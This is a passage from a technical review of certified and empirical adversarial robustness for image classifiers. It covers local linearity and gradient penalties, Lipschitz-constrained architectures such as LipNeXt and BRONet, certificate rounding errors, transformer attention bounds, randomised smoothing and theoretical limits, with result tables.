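| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | about 0.1 |

When adversarial training uses only one or two attack steps, the network learns a jagged loss on which those attacks fail. Four steps are enough to find the adversarial examples anyway, so a jagged loss no longer helps and training has to remove the examples themselves. One-step training had matched PGD training in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but they used a different network and a much smaller attack.

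Local linearity regularisation (LLR) trains on

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ* · ∇L(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. A few gradient steps from a random starting point give an estimate of δ*. Two steps are often enough, because a jagged loss now incurs a penalty instead of offering an escape. With two steps and μ = 0, robust accuracy was 44.5%, where adversarial training with two steps had none.

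It may seem odd that the method works without the slope term. Qin and colleagues show that, with cross-entropy,

|δ · ∇L(x)| ≤ √( 2(γ(ε, x) + e) / p_y )

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of an approximation to the curvature. Cross-entropy bends wherever the probabilities change, so if the network classifies an input confidently and correctly, the loss around it cannot be both steep and straight. The slope term still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

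LLR's best CIFAR-10 network kept 52.8% accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack gave the same figure, as Croce and Hein found when they tested several of these networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | First reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, 18-layer residual network | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, wide residual network | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| PGD adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
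| LLR, wide residual network | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The table exaggerates LLR's lead over adversarial training, because the networks differ in size, training schedule and activation function. When Qin and colleagues retrained the older methods with their own architecture and softplus units, adversarial training reached 49.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and CURE reached 45.5%. A fairer estimate of LLR's lead over adversarial training is therefore three percentage points.

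On ImageNet, LLR trained in 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU processors, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 steps. It was 47.0% accurate under perturbations of 4/255, against 39.7% for adversarial training, and was also more accurate on clean images. The ImageNet attacks were weaker than those on CIFAR-10 because targeting each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. Croce and Hein did not test this network. At 16/255, LLR needed ten steps and lost its advantage. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, against 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

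### Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty

Finlay and Oberman kept the gradient penalty and asked what else it requires. Let s(x) be the gap between the output for the correct class and the highest other output. No perturbation of size up to ε can change the answer if

s(x) ≥ ε‖∇s(x)‖q + ω(ε)

where ω(ε) is now the largest amount by which the gap can fall below its linear approximation, for any input and any perturbation within the budget. A robust network therefore needs a large gap, a small gradient and a small ω. Because ω is a maximum over all inputs, the condition can be very cautious. In the earlier toy function, which is flat up to x = 0.1 and then falls with slope 20, the worst input is just before the bend and ω(ε) = 20ε. At x = 0 the condition guarantees only a third of the true distance, no more than the global Lipschitz constant does.

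For real networks they could only estimate ω from samples, as CLEVER does for its maximum gradient, so the results are not certificates. For their strongest ℓ∞ penalty on CIFAR-10, the estimated upper bound on the error at 8/255 was 55.3%, but attacks raised the error to 58.7%. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images.

Their derivation of the penalty also shows why curvature matters. Suppose the attacker may choose any perturbation but pays a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2κ), and the curvature of the loss is at most C. The attacker's best net gain from a perturbation of size r is then at most

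max over r of [ r‖g‖q + ½Cr² − r²/(2κ) ] = κ‖g‖q² / (2(1 − κC))

which is a squared gradient penalty. As κC approaches 1, the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond that point no gradient penalty bounds the attacker's gain.

To train large networks, Finlay and Oberman avoided double backpropagation by estimating the gradient norm from two values of the loss:

‖∇L(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

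Here d is the gradient scaled to length 1. Training computes d with one backward pass, holds it fixed, and then uses a second backward pass to differentiate the right-hand side with respect to the weights. For ℓ∞ attacks, d is the sign of the gradient divided by √D, where D is the number of input components. On CIFAR-10, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

Finlay and Oberman suggest that the error in this estimate also helps, because curvature in the loss between x and x + hd raises the penalty. But h was only 0.01, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The estimate therefore penalises curvature over less than a hundredth of the distance the attack can cover. LLR searches the whole ball, which may explain much of the difference between the two methods' results at 8/255.

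The penalty's main advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10, training with it took about 5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 11 or 12 for seven-step adversarial training. Under ℓ2 attacks, the strongest penalty also gave the largest average distance to the nearest adversarial example found, 0.81 compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. However, that adversarial training had used ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network made more errors on clean images (20.3% versus 16.3%).

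Training a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 for an undefended one. Finlay and Oberman counted an error only when the correct class was not among the network's top five:

| ImageNet network | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.7% | 70.6% | 97.5% |
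| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% |

The stronger penalty removed a substantial share of the errors at 2/255 but hardly any at 8/255. These networks used an ℓ2 penalty, which does not naturally match ℓ∞ attacks. Finlay and Oberman lacked the resources to train an ImageNet network with multi-step adversarial training, so their claim that the penalty is competitive with it is based only on CIFAR-10.

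## 2017–2026: networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The penalties described so far apply only at the training inputs, noisy copies of them, or points that an attack reaches. They do not prove robustness, because the Jacobian may be larger between those points. From 2017 on, researchers also built networks whose Jacobian norm cannot exceed a known limit at any input. Such a network gives a robustness guarantee for each new image with a single forward pass, but it has less freedom to fit the data.

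Checking a Lipschitz limit at more points does not guarantee that it holds everywhere. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add Gaussian noise to the training inputs and penalise any output change that exceeds L times the input change. Their best MNIST model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while the accuracy of unconstrained models collapsed. They describe this robustness as empirical rather than certified, because training checks the limit only at sampled points.

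### The certificate

Suppose the logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most L in Euclidean length, over all inputs. Let i be the predicted class, j a rival, and eᵢ the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A perturbation δ changes the gap zᵢ − zⱼ by

|(eᵢ − eⱼ) · (f(x + δ) − f(x))| ≤ √2 · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

because eᵢ − eⱼ has length √2. Every gap starts at or above the margin M (measured here from the predicted class), so no rival can catch up as long as

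‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L)

This is the first-order bound of Jakubovitz and Giryes with L in place of the Jacobian norm at x. With L, the bound no longer relies on a first-order approximation, because L limits the slope along the whole path from x to the perturbed input. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the general case of ℓp perturbations. If L is measured in ℓp for both inputs and outputs, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ attacks, the factor is 2.

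For example, suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image the logits 0.90 for cat, 0.60 for dog and −0.20 for ship. The margin is 0.30, so no perturbation shorter than 0.30/√2 ≈ 0.212 can change the predicted class. This certifies the image at a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, the smallest radius usually used in this literature, but not at 72/255 ≈ 0.282.

These margins look tiny compared with those of ordinary networks. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a standard 56-layer residual network and for a 1-Lipschitz network. The standard network's margin is 10.2 at the image itself but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A margin of only 0.34 is enough to give the 1-Lipschitz network a certified radius of 0.24.

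A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, so reporting both shows how much remains unknown.

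The certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary only if the gap shrinks at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the boundary. If a network's slopes are well below its limit L, its certified radii are too small. Most of the designs below therefore try to keep the slopes close to L without exceeding it.

### Estimating the constant of an existing network

The product of the layers' spectral norms is always a valid L, but it is often far too large, as with AlexNet. For example, the matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles one component and halves the other, and diag(0.5, 2) reverses this. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true norm is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the true norm is still 1, but the bound grows to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

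Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*), but good upper bounds are possible. The best-known method for finding them, LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019), uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1.

Here is how LipSDP works for one hidden layer. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvₖ be the resulting difference in what hidden unit k receives, and Δhₖ the difference in what it outputs. Then Δhₖ lies between 0 and Δvₖ, so Δhₖ(Δvₖ − Δhₖ) cannot be negative. Choose a number λₖ ≥ 0 for each unit, and find the smallest L for which

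L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ Σₖ λₖ Δhₖ(Δvₖ − Δhₖ)

holds for every Δx and Δh, where W₂ is the output layer's matrix. The right-hand side is never negative for the real network, so the output difference ‖W₂Δh‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. The inequality is quadratic, which makes the search for L and the λₖ a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with standard solvers.

For a ReLU layer between the weight matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), λ = (0.5, 8) gives L = 1, the exact Lipschitz constant. A simpler variant uses one λ for the whole layer. The best choice here, λ = 4.25, gives L = 2.125, still well below the product bound of 4.

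LipSDP is slow for large networks. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of units. The problem stops being convex when the weights are also variables, so LipSDP is hard to use during training.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the problem into one small problem per layer, so that the time grows only linearly with depth. They also bound the Lipschitz constant within a ball around a given input, where many units behave more simply than they do over all inputs. The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer:

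1. Compute the value that each unit receives at the centre of the ball.
2. Use the results from earlier layers to bound how fast that value can change with the input. Multiplying by the ball's radius gives the range of values the unit can receive.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the unit's activation function over that range. A ReLU that stays on throughout the ball has slope exactly 1, and one that stays off has slope 0.
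4. Choose the λ values for this layer using these narrower slope limits, and pass a matrix that summarises the layers so far to the next step.

The method was tested on a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 units. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the local bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015. No valid bound can be lower than the norm at the centre, so the method is almost exact for small balls.

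In another experiment, they trained two MNIST networks with three hidden layers, one normally and one with the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues. Both reached at least 98% accuracy. They then computed local Lipschitz bounds around 20 images for eight radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The penalised network's bounds were smaller on average at every radius, and it also resisted ℓ2 PGD better. The penalty had thus made the function flatter throughout the balls around those images, as shown by proved bounds rather than measurements at single points. The sample and networks are small, but this is some of the best evidence that penalising J at the data also controls it nearby.

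For the penalised network, the local bounds gave certified radii that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product bound of 236. No one can yet compute such local bounds for networks of the size used on ImageNet, and most researchers have instead changed the layers to make the product bound tight.

### Orthogonal weights

The product bound was loose in the example because the second layer shrank the direction that the first one stretched. An orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I) preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for a chain of them.

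Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, push the weights towards orthogonality with the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖F²

Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the step size both ½, changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999, so a few steps bring it close to 1. Repeating these steps after every weight update takes too long, so Parseval training moves the singular values only part of the way towards 1 each time, which leaves the weights only roughly orthogonal. Later constructions still use the same iteration, including the object detector in *LipSSD* (2026).

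Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This sets the largest singular value to 1 but shrinks all the others by the same factor, so singular values of 2 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.25. After ten such layers, the signal in the weaker direction may have shrunk by a factor of a million, leaving little of its information to build a margin from.

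The power method, the usual way to compute the spectral norm, can also make the certified radius too large, because it approaches the norm from below and gives too small a value if stopped early. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above.

### Activations that preserve length

Even with orthogonal weights, a ReLU network can shorten the vectors passing through it, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Anil, Lucas and Grosse addressed this in 2019 with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MinMax and turns the pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length.

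The absolute value |x| shows the difference between MinMax and ReLU. With MinMax, a first linear layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, the activation turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a second linear layer subtracts the second component from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both linear layers have norm 1. With ReLU, the activation gives (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0))/√2, from which an output layer of norm 1 can recover at most |x|/2, so the slope and the certified radius are both halved.

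### The Cayley transform and its successors

A penalty can only encourage orthogonality, but a formula can guarantee it. Trockman and Kolter (2021) used the Cayley transform. The layer stores an unrestricted square matrix θ and computes its weights in two steps:

A = θ − θᵀ

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

A is skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. Its eigenvalues are imaginary, so I + A always has an inverse. To check that Q is orthogonal, multiply out:

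QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I

The last step works because I + A and I − A commute. In two dimensions, suppose θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ = 0.5. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53°. Every θ gives an orthogonal Q, so training can adjust θ by ordinary gradient descent, differentiating through the formula. After training, one can compute Q once and store it.

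For a convolution, the layer assumes wrap-around at the image borders, so a small complex matrix represents the convolution at each spatial frequency. The layer applies the Cayley transform, with the conjugate transpose, to each of these matrices. It therefore needs an extra Fourier transform before the multiplication and an inverse transform after it, even when the network is only making predictions.

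Several other constructions followed:

- Skew orthogonal convolutions, or SOC (Singla and Feizi, 2021), use the matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is orthogonal for the same kind of A. The layer applies a truncated series directly to its input, so more accurate truncations take longer, and there is no finished kernel to store.
- SLL layers (Araujo and colleagues, 2023) compute x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b), where σ is the ReLU and D is a diagonal matrix. In its simplest form, each entry of D is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ.
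- BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, with fewer columns than rows in θ. This is a reflection: it reverses every direction in the space spanned by θ's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions alone.

Unlike the other layers, SLL isn't orthogonal and includes the activation. Its Jacobian is I − 2θD⁻¹Sθᵀ, where S is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks the active units. The choice of D guarantees that the eigenvalues of θD⁻¹Sθᵀ lie between 0 and 1. The Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz even with ReLU. AOL, an older design, uses the same D to rescale an ordinary weight matrix.

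### Training for a large margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have certificates close to zero, since nothing in its construction makes the margins large. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama dealt with this in 2018 with Lipschitz-margin training. For a target radius ε, they handicap the correct class by √2 · L · ε before computing the loss:

loss = cross-entropy of (z − √2Lε · e_y), with y the correct class

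With the handicap applied, the correct class has the largest logit only if the original margin exceeds √2Lε, which is the condition for a certificate at radius ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the handicap is 0.20.

Later losses refine this. GloRo, from 2021, adds an extra "not certified" class whose logit is the highest rival logit plus √2Lε, so an image is certified when the extra class doesn't have the highest logit. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins are already large, leaving more of the network's limited capacity for the others.

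The scale of the logits affects training, though it cancels out of the certificate. Under cross-entropy, a margin of 0.3 corresponds to a very uncertain prediction, so training with L = 1 keeps favouring larger margins even where they are already sufficient. Allowing a larger L, or dividing the logits by a small temperature, shifts the emphasis towards accuracy. Chiron and colleagues adjust L automatically after each pass through the data. They find the temperature T that makes the network's confidence best match its accuracy on held-out images, then replace L by L/T. In one of their tests, networks trained with L ≈ 32 were best calibrated, while a network already trained with L = 1 needed its logits multiplied by only 1.85. The limit used during training evidently changes what the network learns in a way that rescaling afterwards cannot reproduce.

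### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most certified networks were still small by 2025, with at most 32 million parameters. They attribute this to the computation needed to produce orthogonal matrices from unrestricted ones at every step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices directly and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The ordinary update X − ηG would break orthogonality. LipNeXt's update is, in its basic form:

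1. Compute B = XᵀG, which expresses the gradient relative to the current matrix.
2. Keep only its skew-symmetric part, A = (B − Bᵀ)/2. The symmetric part would stretch or shrink X, and the skew-symmetric part only rotates it.
3. Replace X by X · exp(−ηA), with constant factors absorbed into the step size η.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(ηA), the inverse of exp(−ηA). The new X is a product of two orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal too. (The paper's printed algorithm, which adds the momentum and scaling of the Adam optimiser, omits steps 1 and 2 from the exponent, although its update formula includes them. Without them the exponential would not generally be orthogonal.)

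Matrix exponentials normally take a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the series suffice. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of the exponent A, which now includes the factor −η, is below 0.05. It adds a third-order term for norms up to 0.25 and also a fourth-order term for norms up to 1. The update then adds at most five matrix multiplications.

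The truncation leaves a small error that builds up. In two dimensions, an exponent of norm 0.05 is a rotation by 0.035 radians, and the shortened series lengthens each vector by about 2 parts in 10 million. After 100,000 such steps, each matrix lengthens vectors by 2%, and the errors of successive layers multiply. At the end of each pass through the data, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Every few steps it also goes back to an earlier X and applies half of the rotations accumulated since, which makes training more stable. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

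This optimiser works on matrices but not on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to mix information between neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a plain shift of the image. (Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails for kernels as wide as the image. On a row of four pixels with wrap-around, the kernel (−½, ½, ½, ½) also preserves length. For the small kernels that networks normally use, the claim is true.)

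Each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts one sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

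### Certified accuracy

Hu and colleagues collected these CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without additional images. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC (2021) | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
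| SLL (2023) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Certified accuracy at the smallest radius rose by 12 points in five years. At a radius of 108/255, AOL and SLL still have higher certified accuracy than the other methods but much lower clean accuracy, so the differences between rows partly reflect how each method balances clean accuracy against certified radius.

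Better orthogonal layers explain little of the progress. When networks of 59 to 83 million parameters train with extra images from a diffusion model, certified accuracy at 36/255 is 77.7% with Cayley layers, 78.2% with SOC, 76.8% with SLL and 78.3% with BRONet's reflections. These differences are under two points, so most of the improvement must have come from network design, losses and data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. With extra images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 81.7%.

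On ImageNet, LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. The two radii in this table come from separately trained networks, because a network trained for a large radius gives up much more clean accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | Clean → certified at 36/255 | Clean → certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 45.6% → 35.0% | 18.8% → 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% → 37.6% | – |
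| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3% → 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% → 40.3% | 40.2% → 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% → 41.2% | 41.0% → 22.4% |

LipNeXt's results appear to be the best deterministic ones as of late 2026. Its gain over LiResNet is large at radius 1, but at 36/255 BRONet trained with extra images comes within half a percentage point of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which is 23 times BRONet's size. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a 2,048-channel network from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

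These radii are very small for an image of this size. A perturbation of 4/255 on every component of a 224-by-224 colour image, half the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, has an ℓ2 length of

(4/255) × √(224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 6.1

A length of 6.1 is 43 times the radius of 36/255 and six times the radius of 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all the components changes each one by less than a tenth of a grey level, and one of length 1 changes each by two thirds of a level. A 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 8.6 to certify an image at radius 6.1. The certificates are more useful against concentrated changes, since a perturbation of length 36/255 can change a single component by 36 levels. They prove robustness, which testing cannot do, but only against much weaker attackers than adversarial training usually faces.

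### Errors in the certifying program

The proof above assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a formally verified certifier and found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which that implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed.

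Certificates from a verified certifier can still be wrong, because the network's own computations are rounded. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a verified program that computes in exact arithmetic. When the network's weights are chosen to cause such failures, the program wrongly certifies even unaltered test images at the usual perturbation budgets. Murray proposes a method that includes a bound on the network's rounding error and remains efficient. Rounding error matters more as networks use fewer digits. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, and its weights are orthogonal only to within rounding error.

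### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many vision systems, are harder to bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih showed in 2021 that dot-product attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and the weights are a softmax of the dot products between them. Because the tokens determine both the weights and the values being averaged, the slope can grow without limit.

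A case with three one-dimensional tokens, t, c and −c, is enough to prove it. Leaving out the learned matrices, the output for the token t is

( t·exp(t²) + c·exp(tc) − c·exp(−tc) ) / ( exp(t²) + exp(tc) + exp(−tc) )

At t = 0, all three weights are one third and the output is zero. Its derivative with respect to t is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. For any proposed L, the derivative exceeds L when c is large enough. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens have bounded size, but it may be very large. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem because it divides by the spread of each token's entries, which can be close to zero.

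Kim and colleagues made attention Lipschitz by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) uses a scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalisation with simple centring.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the dot product and controlled everything around it:

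- They divide the dot products by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Two vectors whose entries have a root mean square of 1 can have a dot product as large as d, so this keeps the scores at or below 1.
- A standard transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every block. They take a weighted average instead, with weight 1/N on the block and 1 − 1/N on the input, where N is the number of layers. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average.
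- They remove layer normalisation and limit the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

With 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10, their language model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to relax the weight limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. A certificate from such a bound is useless, because any realistic margin divided by 10²⁶⁴ is practically zero. They measure changes by the root mean square of each token's entries, so these bounds are not comparable with those for pixels.

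The true constant is probably far smaller than the bound of 10²⁶⁴, because the looseness of the product bound compounds over many layers. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so its behaviour on real text is far from the worst case. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

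### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids these restrictions on the network's design. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names it and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to ℓ2 certification. Smoothing takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and returns the most common answer. If the top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under this noise, the answer cannot change within a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹ of each class probability 1/σ-Lipschitz, however steep the original classifier is. But estimating the probabilities by sampling takes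 thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image and leaves a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of a false certificate. Hu and colleagues consider even that chance unacceptable where security is critical. Speed can matter as much. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use a Lipschitz network to label every pixel of a street scene. They compute comparable certificates about 600 times faster than smoothing does, in under a tenth of a second for a 1,024-by-1,024 image.

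## 2018–2026: theoretical limits

Certified networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and their guarantees cover only small perturbations. Theory suggests that accurate classifiers with small Jacobians exist for standard image datasets, but that representing them can take many parameters and finding them can take a great deal of data.

### Simple functions that ReLU networks cannot represent

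Certificates for Lipschitz networks usually rely on the product of the layers' norms. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, asked which functions a ReLU network can compute when that product is bounded. Their example is the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and which a ReLU network computes as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). For ℓ∞ perturbations, the norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The first layer, which maps x to (x, −x), therefore has norm 1, and the second, which adds the two units, has norm 2. Their product is 2, twice the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

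No other ReLU network does better. The proof gives a score to the network's output along a straight line through the input space. The score is the sum of all the rises and falls in the output's slope, plus the size of the slope at each far end. A straight line of slope 1 scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The absolute value scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Applying a ReLU never increases the score, and a weighted sum of units scores at most the weighted sum of their scores. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest score by at most its norm, so the whole network scores at most 2k, and |x| requires k ≥ 2.

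The problem grows with every bend. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and m bends scores 2m + 2, so it needs k ≥ m + 1. With nine bends, the certificates are ten times smaller than they should be. (Huster and colleagues extend the theorem to ℓ2 with the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞, which is false in general, although |x| does cost ReLU networks the same factor of 2 in ℓ2.)

Huster and colleagues saw the effect when they penalised the product of norms while training an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. The certified region grew at first, but stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region, even on the training images. Adding layers helped little. They concluded that the networks were underfitting and needed more expressive power.

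One remedy is to bound two layers jointly, which gives the exact Lipschitz constant for |x| but is still loose for functions that oscillate. Replacing ReLU with GroupSort, MinMax or the absolute value works better, because each can represent |x| with norm 1.

### Accurate and robust classifiers for separated classes

Other researchers had argued that accuracy and robustness may inherently conflict, and constructed a data distribution on which every accurate classifier is vulnerable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in that example overlap, and proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict when classes are separated.

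Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest value. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An input of class y has f_y = 0, and all its other values are at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r leaves f_y below 1 and the others above 1, so the answer stays correct. The theorem claims the Lipschitz limit only near the data, but the proof gives it over the whole input space.

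Yang and colleagues then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes). The last column is the theorem's r (half the distance between training images) divided by the usual budget.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Between training images | Test to training images | r / ε |
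|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Huster and colleagues reported a similar existence result. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in ℓ2 distance from the nearest image of another class, so there exists a function that certifies those images at half that distance, 2.29. That radius is 16 times the 36/255 at which LipNeXt certifies 73% of test images.

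Two images are far apart in ℓ∞ if even one pixel differs greatly, so unrelated photographs are almost bound to be separated. The measured separation between 50,000 images is therefore only weak evidence about the distance between all possible images of cats and all possible images of dogs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to whole classes while the measurements cover only samples, but they point out that close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets.

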